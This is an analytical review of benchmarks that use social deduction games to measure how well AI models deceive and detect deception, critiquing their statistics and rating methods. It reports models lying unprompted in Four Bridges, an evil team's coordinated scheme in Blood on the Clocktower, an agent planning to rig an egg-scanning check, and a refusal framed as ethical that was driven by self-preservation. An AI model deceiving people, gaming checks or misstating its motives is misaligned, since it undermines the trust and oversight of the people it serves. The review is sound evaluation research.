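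In their second ratings, the small models suspected the target more and trusted the werewolf more than in their first. The large models improved on both, trusting the werewolf less and suspecting the target very slightly less. Each model could see its first rating when it gave the second, which may have made it adjust less. The comparison included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so it leaves out the strongest players.

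### Mini-Mafia's three scores

Mini-Mafia (September 2025) reduces the game to one decision, so that each role needs a different skill. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to disclose what they know convincingly, and the villager has to detect which of them is lying. Costa and Vicente link the three skills in one formula for the mafia's chance of winning, *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

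Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's at disclosing, and *v* is the villager's at detecting. If the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, the right-hand side is zero and the mafia wins half the time. If the detective is more convincing, with *m* − *d* = −1, the mafia wins 27% of games against a villager with *v* = 1 and 12% against one with *v* = 2. On combinations of models that weren't used to fit the formula, its squared error was 77% smaller than that of predicting the same win rate every time.

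But in the formula, *v* represents how reliably the villager follows whoever argues better, which isn't quite the ability to detect lies. A high *v* helps only when the detective argues better than the mafioso. If the mafioso is more convincing, with *m* − *d* = 0.5, a villager with *v* = 1 loses 62% of games and one with *v* = 2 loses 73%.

The plain win rates avoid this problem. Each of the ten models played each role in 500 games, 100 against each of five fixed models that filled the other two seats.

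| Model | Wins as villager (detecting) | Wins as detective (disclosing) | Wins as mafioso (deceiving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 83.6% | 72.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.6% | 72.0% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 62.6% | 63.4% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 59.0% | 67.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.8% | 74.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 50.2% | 21.0% |
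| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | 70.8% | 35.6% |

Surprisingly, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was by far the best detector in the first column, and Claude Sonnet 4 came last, below models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When Costa and Vicente counted correct votes instead of wins, Grok scored 85.7% and Sonnet 50.6%. Guessing between two suspects would score 50%.

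Grok's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the last six models can't be reliably ranked. With 500 games each, two models have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the last six are within five points of each other. The data support the conclusion that Sonnet 4 detected deception no better than much smaller models, but not that it was the worst. GPT-5 Mini's lead as detective is also within the margin of error.

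The reply format may partly explain the ranking. The prompt told players to name their vote first and give any reasoning afterward. Grok 3 Mini reasons before answering, whereas Claude models do so only if the tester turns reasoning on, and Costa and Vicente ran GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning effort. In Wei and colleagues' word game, a model voted no better than chance until the prompt let it reason first. Running Sonnet 4 with reasoning on would be an easy way to test this explanation.

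Scoring the roles separately also reveals failures that have little to do with persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B won 22.6% of its games as detective, mostly because in 69.9% of them it never told anyone that it was the detective. GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time. A villager can't detect much if the only player with evidence keeps it secret, so detection scores are fair only if every villager plays with the same detectives, as in Mini-Mafia.

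### When looking suspicious is the goal

In ordinary Werewolf, a suspicious-looking player is either a werewolf or an innocent, so voting for the most suspicious player is a decent rule. A model can follow it without considering what each player wants. Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* (June 2026) makes this rule unreliable by adding a Jester, who wins by being voted out. If that happens, the villagers and the werewolves both lose.

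The game has ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. There is no seer, because reliable inspections would remove the ambiguity. Three models played 20 games each, with the same model playing every role in a game. In half the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked for it before.

| | Jester | Villagers | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 games | 55% | 37% | 8% |
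| Range across the six groups of ten games | 30–70% | 20–60% | 0–20% |

The abstract gives the Jester's win rate as 60% to 70%, but only four of the six groups fall in that range. Each group has ten games, so the differences between models are mostly noise.

In a more informative control experiment with GPT-4.1, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, and the village won all 11 games. With the Jester present and the roles shuffled in the same way, the village won 35% of games and the Jester won 58%.

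Those figures are close to what a village would get if it always identified the Jester and the two werewolves but couldn't tell which was which. Suppose it votes them out in random order and nobody dies at night. The Jester wins unless both werewolves are voted out first, so it wins two games in three and the villagers win the rest. GPT-4.1's villagers may therefore have been good at noticing deceivers but poor at working out what each one wanted. If so, they would have scored highly on spotting false statements even in games they lost.

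The werewolves' votes support the same conclusion. A werewolf should never help vote out the Jester, but GPT-4.1's werewolves did so on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, even though their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

To test whether anyone could have told a Jester from a werewolf, Mittal then had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guess the players' roles. It labelled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time, which Mittal compares with the 25% expected from picking one of four roles at random. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the two roles.

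That conclusion is too strong, because 25% is the wrong baseline. Only one player in ten is the Jester, so a judge that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would find the Jester 10% of the time, and one that labeled everyone a villager would never find it. The judge's 83.5% success with villagers suggests that it used the label "villager" often. Interpreting the 25.1% requires knowing how often the judge mislabeled other players as the Jester. Even performance at chance would show only that DeepSeek-V3.1 can't find the difference.

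A tester who adds a Jester should ask the players during the game for separate probabilities that each player is a werewolf and that each is the Jester. A single suspicion score, like the one Mittal's harness collects after every statement, does not distinguish a werewolf, whom the village most needs to remove, from the Jester, whom it must keep.

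## Rating models separately in each role

Suppose two equally good models play a version of Werewolf in which the villagers win 60% of games. One model plays for the village in 80 of its 100 games and the other in only 20. The first can expect 56 wins and the second 44. If roles are dealt at random in an eight-player game with two werewolves, a model with one seat is a werewolf in only a quarter of its games, so its overall win rate mostly reflects how it plays for the village.

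Giving every model the same number of games on each side fixes both problems, but a single score can still hide large differences in how well a model plays each role. Only role-specific ratings, which score each role separately, show these differences. Clocktower Radio is a public leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, a game like Werewolf in which each player has a different special power and dead players can keep talking. In May 2026 it rated Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost equally, at 1691 and 1684. Gemini had won 81% of its games on the good (ordinary) side and 45% on the evil (hidden) side, while DeepSeek had won 67% and 63%. A tester who wants a model that catches liars might choose Gemini, but one worried about concealment has more reason to examine DeepSeek.

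### Turning wins into ratings

A win rate also depends on the opponents. The Elo system, which comes from chess, allows for this by giving each player a rating *R*. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B) / 400)).

If A is 430 points ahead, the exponent is −430/400 = −1.075, and 10^(−1.075) is about 0.084. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.084, or about 92%. A lead of 100 points gives A a 64% chance, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

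Traditional Elo adjusts both ratings after every game. The winner gains *K* × (1 − P), where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and *K* sets the size of the steps, and the loser drops by the same amount. With *K* = 32, a 92% favourite gains about 2.5 points by winning and drops about 29.5 by losing. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, which makes sense for a person whose play changes over time but not for an AI model that stays the same. A Bradley–Terry model predicts results with the same formula as Elo, but its ratings are the ones that make the whole record most probable, so the order has no effect.

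Only the differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful. *Game Arena* gives its lowest-rated model an Elo rating of 0, while Clocktower Radio sets the average at 1500, so their ratings can't be compared directly.

To rate the roles separately, a tester can give each model a rating *H* for the hidden side and a rating *O* for the ordinary side. The chance *p* that model A's hidden players beat model B's ordinary players is then

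ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *H*_A − *O*_B + *c*,

where *c* is how far the rules favour the hidden side. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

### How many games a role needs

If a model's true win rate in a role is *p*, the 95% margin of error after *n* independent games is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Games in the role | Margin at a 50% win rate | Margin at an 80% win rate | The 50% margin in Elo points |
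|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±11 points | ±100 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points | ±69 |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±4 points | ±31 |

A comparison of two models includes the sampling error in both of their win rates. After 50 games each, two evenly matched models could plausibly differ by up to about 20 percentage points by chance alone.

These counts include only games played in one role. A model with one randomly dealt seat in an eight-player game needs about 400 games to be the seer 50 times, so a tester who wants to rate models as the seer should assign roles instead of dealing them at random. A game in which one model fills all four plain villager seats still produces only one result, so extra copies of the model don't reduce the number of games needed.

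Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that each match consists of two games with the same special roles, and the models swap teams between them, so every model plays equal numbers of good and evil games. Win rates can still change considerably from one copy of the leaderboard to the next. In a copy slightly earlier than the May one, Kimi K2.6 was first after 34 matches, with a 74% win rate as evil. By the May copy, it was second, and its evil win rate had dropped to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's evil win rate fell from 55% to 45%. New opponents may account for some of this, but Kimi's 74% already had a margin of error of about 15 points.

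### Game-theoretic evaluation

An average gives the most weight to the most common task. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding models, each designed to get the highest rating. With Elo, the new models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the test prompts, at the expense of other skills. With the researchers' alternative to Elo, the models stayed more varied. In *Game Arena*'s Werewolf, the most common task is playing a plain villager, the role of four of the eight players.

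Their alternative treats the evaluation itself as a game. The version that *Game Arena* uses for Werewolf starts with a table of win rates, in which *v*(*m*, *r*) is the share of games that model *m* won in role *r*. Three imaginary players then make a choice each. One picks a role *r*, and the other two pick models A and B. Their payoffs are

- *v*(A, *r*) − *v*(B, *r*) for the player who picked A,
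- the negative of that for the player who picked B,
- |*v*(A, *r*) − *v*(B, *r*)| for the player who picked the role.

The two model players therefore score best by choosing the model that does better in the role, while the role player scores best by choosing a role that separates the models. Before solving this game, the program replaces each pair of win rates with the probability that A's true win rate is higher than B's. A noisy comparison gives a probability close to 50%, so the role player gains little from it.

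The program then looks for a correlated equilibrium, which assigns a probability to every combination of role, A and B so that a player who learns only its own part of the combination can't expect to gain by switching. There are usually many, and the program takes the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most widely. Otherwise the result might depend on a single role. A model's rating is its average lead over an opponent and role drawn from these probabilities. To get margins of error, the program resamples the recorded games 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratings each time.

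A small example shows what this changes. Suppose there are only two models and X is better than Y in every role.

| Role | Seats | X wins | Y wins | Y's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 | 46% | 42% | −4 |
| Seer | 1 | 58% | 48% | −10 |
| Doctor | 1 | 57% | 55% | −2 |
| Villager | 4 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

Both model players always pick X, so the role player gets zero whichever role it picks. The maximum-entropy rule therefore weights the four roles equally, and Y's rating is the average of the four gaps, −4.5 points. An average over seats would give −3.5, because it counts the villager four times and the seer once. The role player's preference for roles that separate the models has no effect here, and matters only when different models lead in different roles.

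X's own rating is zero because X is compared only with itself at equilibrium. In general, no rating can be clearly above zero, because players would gain by switching to any model with a positive average lead. The top rating will always be near zero, whether the leader is a weak model among weaker ones or a much stronger model a year later, so these ratings can't show progress over time.

Liu and colleagues also replace ordinary entropy with a version that makes copies of an option share its weight. Under ordinary entropy, the most spread-out choice between A and B gives each half, but adding two copies of B raises B's total share to three quarters, even though the copies offer nothing new. The *Game Arena* report describes only the maximum-entropy rule, so several near-identical models from one company might still affect its ratings.

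### Game Arena's Werewolf ratings

The ratings below come from 31,472 games in early 2026, in which eight models played in mixed groups.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 |
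| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 |

The more elaborate method ranks the models in the same order as Elo. It separates Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2 more clearly than Elo does, but it is worse at separating GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5, or the two Grok models from each other. This only partly supports the report's claim that it distinguishes the top models better. The leader's interval is very narrow mostly because the method keeps the leader near zero in every sample. It is unclear whether the percentages are differences in win rate or in the adjusted probabilities, so the order is safer to quote than the sizes of the differences.

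The breakdown by role is more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both lost ground as the seer, and GPT-5 mini lost ground in every role. The organisers suggest that the first two had trouble sharing private information without drawing suspicion. That is plausible, but a seer can also fail by checking the wrong players or by dying before it has learned anything. Someone could settle this by counting in the logs how often each model's seer found a werewolf, announced it and was believed.

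A second analysis uses a "substitution index" to measure how a team's performance changes when one model replaces another. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped the team in every role. *Game Arena*'s data are therefore close to the example of X and Y, in which the ratings are averages over roles. The printed formula for the index is positive when the original model was better, but the text beneath it gives the opposite interpretation, so anyone reusing the index should check its sign.

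The organisers also tried scoring behaviour directly, with little success. The share of correct identifications was about 0.65 for every model, and a score for successful votes was close to 1 for all of them. The organisers think capable models agree on a target during the discussion and then vote with the group, so votes reveal little about what each model worked out for itself. Role-specific win rates do differ between models, although they don't show why.

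The leaderboard has changed since Kelly announced it with results from 22 January 2026, when the two Gemini 3 models were on top. By 2 April, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.4 was first with a rating of 0.00078 (about 0.08%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was second with −0.003776. The method guarantees that the new leader's rating is almost the same as the old leader's. The April ranking predates GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, so it doesn't show which model is best at Werewolf now.

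### Failed games and lost games

Unreadable replies can also lower a model's rating. They lead to skipped turns in *Game Arena* and forfeits in *Multicultural Spyfall*, and the ratings don't distinguish these from bad play.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* keeps the two kinds of failure apart. Its model first estimates the chance that a game ends early, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves. It then estimates the chance of a win, draw or loss in games that finish properly. For a model that breaks off some of its own games,

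P(win) = P(game finishes) × P(win, given that it finishes).

Suppose one model fails to finish 20 of its 100 games and wins 48 of the other 80, while a second model finishes all 100 and also wins 48. Both win 48% across all 100 games, but the first wins 60% of the games it finishes, so it may be the better player and only need a harness that tolerates more errors.

The framework estimates both parts from a small set of shared skills, using about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 models and some humans. All 30 are two-player games, where it is clear who caused a failure. In a hidden-role game, the log has to record which model caused it. Otherwise a reliable model would get a poor reliability score because of its teammates.

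The win rate in finished games can overstate the skill of a model that tends to garble its replies when it is losing. The chess matches in *Game Arena* suggest that models do this. In games where a model needed many retries, typically only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, and a common error was a move that failed to get the king out of check. If a werewolf also garbles its replies mainly when it is losing, leaving those games out removes likely defeats. A tester should therefore report both numbers for each role, as well as the plain win rate.

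### Are models better at hiding or at finding?

Three sets of results seem to answer this question, but none of them does.

Foaster's Werewolf benchmark gave each model one Elo rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. The Decoder reported in 2025 that seven models played 210 games and that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. Each overall rating is the average of the model's two role ratings, and the two villager figures marked "about" were calculated from that average.

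| Model | As werewolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 | 1239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1077 | about 1275 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 931 | about 1029 |
| Average | 1151 | about 1249 |

Five of the seven models have a higher rating as villagers than as werewolves, and the villagers' average is 98 points higher. This may not mean that models detect deception better than they conceal their role, because rules that favour the village would also produce this gap. Compared with the other models in the same role, GPT-5 stands out more as a werewolf (357 points above average) than as a villager (227).

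Even these comparisons are imprecise because each model played few games. The 210 games were split evenly among 21 pairs of models, so each pair played ten and each model played about 30 per role. For a model that wins half of those 30, the margin of error is around 130 Elo points. The margin is wider for GPT-5, which won 58 of its 60 games. That record is compatible with a true win rate from 89% to 99%, which would put GPT-5 roughly 360 to 810 points above its average opponent.

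The second set of results comes from Carrot-Parsnip, a very small game designed to be cheap to run. Four players are Carrots and one is secretly the Parsnip. After three rounds of talk, the players vote, and anyone who gets at least three votes is out. The Carrots win if they remove the Parsnip. Five inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 played a 250-game tournament, with 50 games per model in each role. The columns below keep their original headings.

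| Model | "Parsnip wins" | "Carrot wins" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 of 50 (78%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 of 50 (32%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Ministral 8B | 13 of 50 (26%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 50 (26%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11 of 50 (22%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

According to the table, Grok was far better than the others at hiding and about average at finding. The game's designer drew the opposite conclusion, that Grok was much better as a Carrot but not clearly better as the Parsnip.

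The headings are most likely swapped. In an earlier run of 250 games in which GPT-4o mini played every seat, the Carrots won 25.2%, which is close to the 26% in GPT-4o mini's first column and far from the 62% in its second. If so, Grok won 78% of its games as a Carrot and 64% as the Parsnip, which is consistent with the designer's conclusion. The published table is therefore not reliable evidence that Grok is especially good at lying.

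A further experiment tested whether Grok was just voting out the player whose style differed from its own. Four copies of Grok played with Claude 3 Haiku, and the rules said that there might be no Parsnip. Grok voted Haiku out in 46% of 50 games when Haiku was the Parsnip, but in only 10% of 50 games when everyone was a Carrot. Style may have had some effect, but it can't explain most of the difference. Testers of Spyfall and Werewolf could easily copy this control.

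Clocktower Radio's results are the most recent of the three. By May 2026, good teams had won 931 of 1,560 games (60%), and 25 of the 27 models won more often on the good team than on the evil team. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model that did better as evil, winning 37% of its evil games and 13% of its good ones. GPT-5 mini on its low reasoning setting won 22% on both sides.

Raw win rates like these can't answer the question because they depend on three things. The first is the rules, which set the baseline. In Carrot-Parsnip, a Parsnip that blends in perfectly wins 80% of games if the group always removes someone, and about 95% if each Carrot votes for another player at random. A Parsnip that wins 64% of games is therefore doing worse than chance, even though it wins most of them.

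The opponents matter just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won all ten of its games as the Parsnip against Carrots played by Grok 4.1 Fast, but only five of nine when Sonnet played both roles. These samples are tiny.

Even a perfect rating system can't show that a model hides better than it finds, although it can show that one model hides better than another. In the formula with *H*, *O* and *c*, adding one to every model's *H* and subtracting one from *c* leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the two ratings have no common zero. The same objection applies to any comparison of Elo ratings for deception and detection in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us sandbox.

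A tester can answer the narrower question of whether a change improves a model more on one side than on the other. Clocktower Radio includes five models at two reasoning settings.

| Model | Change with more reasoning | Good win rate | Evil win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Low to medium | 22% → 52% | 22% → 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off to on | 54% → 67% | 28% → 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low to medium | 72% → 76% | 47% → 60% |
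| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Low to medium | 58% → 60% | 33% → 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Low to medium | 48% → 39% | 34% → 30% |

More reasoning helped the first two models more as good players and the next two more as evil ones, while the last model did worse on both sides. Most of these changes could be chance, because each model played so few games and the opponents differed between settings. The results give no evidence that more reasoning generally helps deception more than detection, or the reverse. A better test would run each setting on both sides against the same opponents, for several hundred games per side.

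Comparing models with people would also give the two scales a common baseline. People could first play every role to establish how often each side wins. A model could then replace the people in the hidden roles in some games and in the ordinary roles in others. If the model raised the hidden side's win rate more than the ordinary side's, it would be better at hiding than at detecting hidden players, relative to people.

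### Teamwork in Blood on the Clocktower

The strongest results so far come from 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower that the podcaster Patel (2026) ran and reported in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

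GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win about 92% of games between them. Patel's games cost about $52 each, so the samples are small, but even if the true gap were 100 points smaller, Astra should still win about 87%. The ratings combine results from both sides of the game, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in lying and how much in catching liars.

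Patel describes one game in which Astra's evil team beat a good team of Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that gets a hint about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power works even if the Baron is dead. Alex privately told Harper, "I'm expendable," and suggested that Harper accuse him. Harper did so, and the village executed Alex. The real Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, then announced that Alex had been the Baron. Harper now looked like an honest Investigator who had caught an evil player, and became the most trusted player in the game.

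This plan depended on predicting what an honest player would later discover and using that discovery to support a lie. The measures of concealment based on single statements would miss this, because the accusation against Alex and the Undertaker's report were both true. But Patel chose this one game because it was impressive, so it doesn't show how often models manage such a scheme. Counting how often evil players propose a joint plan, and how often they carry it out, would show whether it was typical.

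Such teamwork was largely missing a year earlier. In an October 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 played Blood on the Clocktower. A reader who went through a few dozen of the games found that the evil players hardly planned together, though they knew who their partners were and could send private messages. The Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds, which evil players can safely claim, but the Demons in these games did not pass them on. When explicitly prompted to share this information, evil players did so, but did nothing beyond that. The Spy, an evil player who sees everyone's role, wrote the roles down in private notes and never told a teammate.

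The good players had the opposite problem and agreed too easily. In one game, a player invented a rule about the Investigator, and three teammates repeated it as a reason to vote for an execution. The executed player happened to be the Demon, so the good team won, and the game would count as successful detection in a win rate.

The contrast between the two tests fits the steep rise in Patel's ratings, but it doesn't measure progress, because the prompts and software differed, the older test used only Claude models, and both accounts rely on hand-picked games. Running Claude Opus 4 in Patel's harness would directly test whether the older model fails to plan with its partners there too, or whether the earlier set-up prompted it too little to do so.

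## Judging what a game result says about deception elsewhere

When Felix claimed to be the seer, he was following instructions. His prompt made him a werewolf, and everyone at the table had agreed to a game in which some players lie. His success shows an ability to deceive but not an inclination, meaning how likely a model is to deceive when it could just as well be honest. GPT-6 Astra's elaborate scheme in Blood on the Clocktower is also evidence only of ability, and a model that plays a werewolf very well may never lie to a user.

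A low score is just as ambiguous, because a werewolf that loses on the first day may be a poor liar, have refused to lie, or have misread the rules. A high score can also come partly from the harness, as in AmongUs-X, which offers its impostors ready-made lies.

### Is a lie in a game a real lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a deceptive character may be like an actor, who says false things without meaning to fool anyone. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, that cast it as a secret service agent just after a security breach at its facility. In the prompt, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini lied, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers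 asked who was likely to have written such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Smith and colleagues also ask whether a deceptive act is planned. A dog may whine at the door without needing to go out because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. They call only the bluff tactical deception, so by their example, a lie told in a game can be tactical.

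A tester could find out which kind of lie Felix is telling by copying the game just before he speaks and having the moderator in the copy show everyone Greta's seer card. If Felix still claims to be the seer, he is repeating a standard werewolf move. If he changes his story, he is tracking what the villagers believe. That skill would be worrying in any setting, but the test would not show whether he would use it to deceive a user.

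Golechha and Garriga-Alonso defend games as a proxy for situations where deception helps an agent reach its goals. They argue that it is surprisingly hard to make models deceive in other tests, most of which script the lie or push the model into it. But they too say that their game measures the capability to deceive, not the willingness.

### Games without an instruction to deceive

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to deceive more directly. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which hold food. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, and two agents who share one get a point each. An agent that enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is. Its prompt describes this knowledge as secret but contains no instruction to deceive anyone, and the agent can get the full two points whether or not it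 warns the others.

Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 runs, and they behaved deceptively in 73% of the 392 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Only one run fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. But the two Claude models usually did more than stay silent, as Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs and Fable 5 did so in 82%.

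These rates changed sharply when the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew the death room. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Fable 5's and Grok 4.6's stayed high. The number of runs with false statements rose from one to 42. In 39 of those, the informed agent denied having the information when another agent asked. The prospect of a direct question apparently led most models to be honest and a few to lie. A single deception rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

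Casey and colleagues expect these tendencies to matter outside the game, because deployed agents also have goals and private information. That is plausible, but the agents were prompted to maximise their scores, and a model that sees the situation as a game may care less about harming the other players, which would make the measured rates of deception too high. The researchers also suggest that models that suspect a test would deceive less, which would make the rates too low. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

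Permission to lie also affects how often agents lie. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announce what they will do next and then act. Without permission to lie, 44% of their announcements were dishonest, and with permission 65% were. But the researchers counted every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, even if an agent threatened an attack and then changed its mind. Most of the increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34%, while promising peace and then attacking hardly became more common. A werewolf's prompt gives the same kind of permission, so its lies are a poor guide to what the model does without it.

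### LieCraft

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) kept the hidden roles but let the models choose them. Before each of three missions, each of the five players secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn what everyone else chose. A mission lasts up to five rounds. In each round, the players take turns secretly playing a card from a shared hand, and the game then reveals the five cards in shuffled order. The players discuss the cards and vote on whether to end the mission early. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote.

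A defector who escapes accusation earns a bonus if the mission produces enough sabotage cards or ends early. Even when all five players cooperate perfectly, there is about a 9% chance that they produce three sabotage cards through bad luck, so a lone defector can plausibly blame the draw.

The game uses the same rules in ten settings. The default is a fantasy quest. In the hospital setting, defectors secretly give some patients priority over others, and in the insurance setting they deny claims for profit. The paper's introduction also mentions loan officers, but its list of settings has no separate one for loans.

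The table shows how often each of the 12 models chose to defect. The last column is an overall skill rating from TrueSkill, which rates players in games with more than two players and starts everyone at 25.

| Model | All ten settings | Fantasy | Hospital | Skill rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 71% | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 15% | 64% | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 43% | 29% | 25.7 |
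| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28% | 46% | 27% | 24.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 8% | 18% | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 43% | 44% | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 21% | 27.2 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 16% | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 3% | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11% | 16% | 9% | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 0% | 33.7 |

The results only partly fit the idea that models behave worse when a setting is obviously a game. Averaged over the models, defection was more common in the fantasy quest (40%) than in the hospital (27%), but it was even more common in the financial crisis (46%), and Gemma 3 27B defected far more in the hospital than in the quest. Qwen2.5 defected in 88% of fantasy missions and 5% of insurance ones, so testing it only in the fantasy game would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the insurance setting.

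Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the games in which it defected. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at identifying defectors. Models that accused more accurately also tended to sabotage more successfully, so Olson and colleagues conclude that the two skills develop together.

Both top results come from the role the model usually avoided. Claude defected in only 5% of missions. By the published rates, about nine in ten of its defections were in the fantasy quest or in a criminal setting with the moral roles reversed, where the defector sides with undercover police. Gemini cooperated in only 20% of missions, and only cooperators' accusations count. Letting models choose their role measures inclination well, but it leaves a small and unusual sample for measuring ability. A tester can measure both by running a second batch of games with roles assigned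 at random.

The abstract's claim that all the models are willing to act unethically is barely true of Claude, which defected in at most 2% of missions in each of the eight remaining settings. A model that defects may simply be trying to win, because players win by scoring the most points, and Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that defecting would earn more points on average. The prompt also includes the rules, cards and points, so even the hospital setting is recognisably a game. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out the strongest ones available then because of their cost.

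A further experiment by Olson and colleagues gives good evidence that a model's willingness to deceive is separate from its ability to do so. They tested versions of the open models with their tendency to refuse requests removed. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. Yet the altered models were worse at achieving their goals.

### When a model declines the role

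In the AI Village saboteur game (2026), some agents refused to deceive or lost their nerve. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents, each with its own computer, built a role-playing game together and communicated through a shared chat. Every day each agent secretly rolled a die, and anyone who rolled a 1 was a saboteur until the next day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the role-playing game unnoticed. The other agents could call as many as four meetings a day to vote someone out.

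GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg-scanning procedure so that it could later get an egg past the check, but it backed out because it might be caught. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage at all. It presented this as an ethical decision, but its reasoning was that the others might vote it out and stop it from working on the game. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both Sonnet models complied without hesitation when they were later saboteurs again, so a refusal on one day is weak evidence that a model will refuse on another.

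Refusals can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model is the hidden player in 100 games, refuses to do anything deceptive in 40, and escapes detection in 36 of the other 60. If the tester counts refusals as losses, the model succeeds in 36% of games. If the tester leaves refusals out, it succeeds in 60%. If the score is how often the hidden player avoids being voted out, and nobody suspects the model when it refuses, it succeeds in 76%. A tester should publish the number of refusals next to the score and read the logs for the model's stated reasons.

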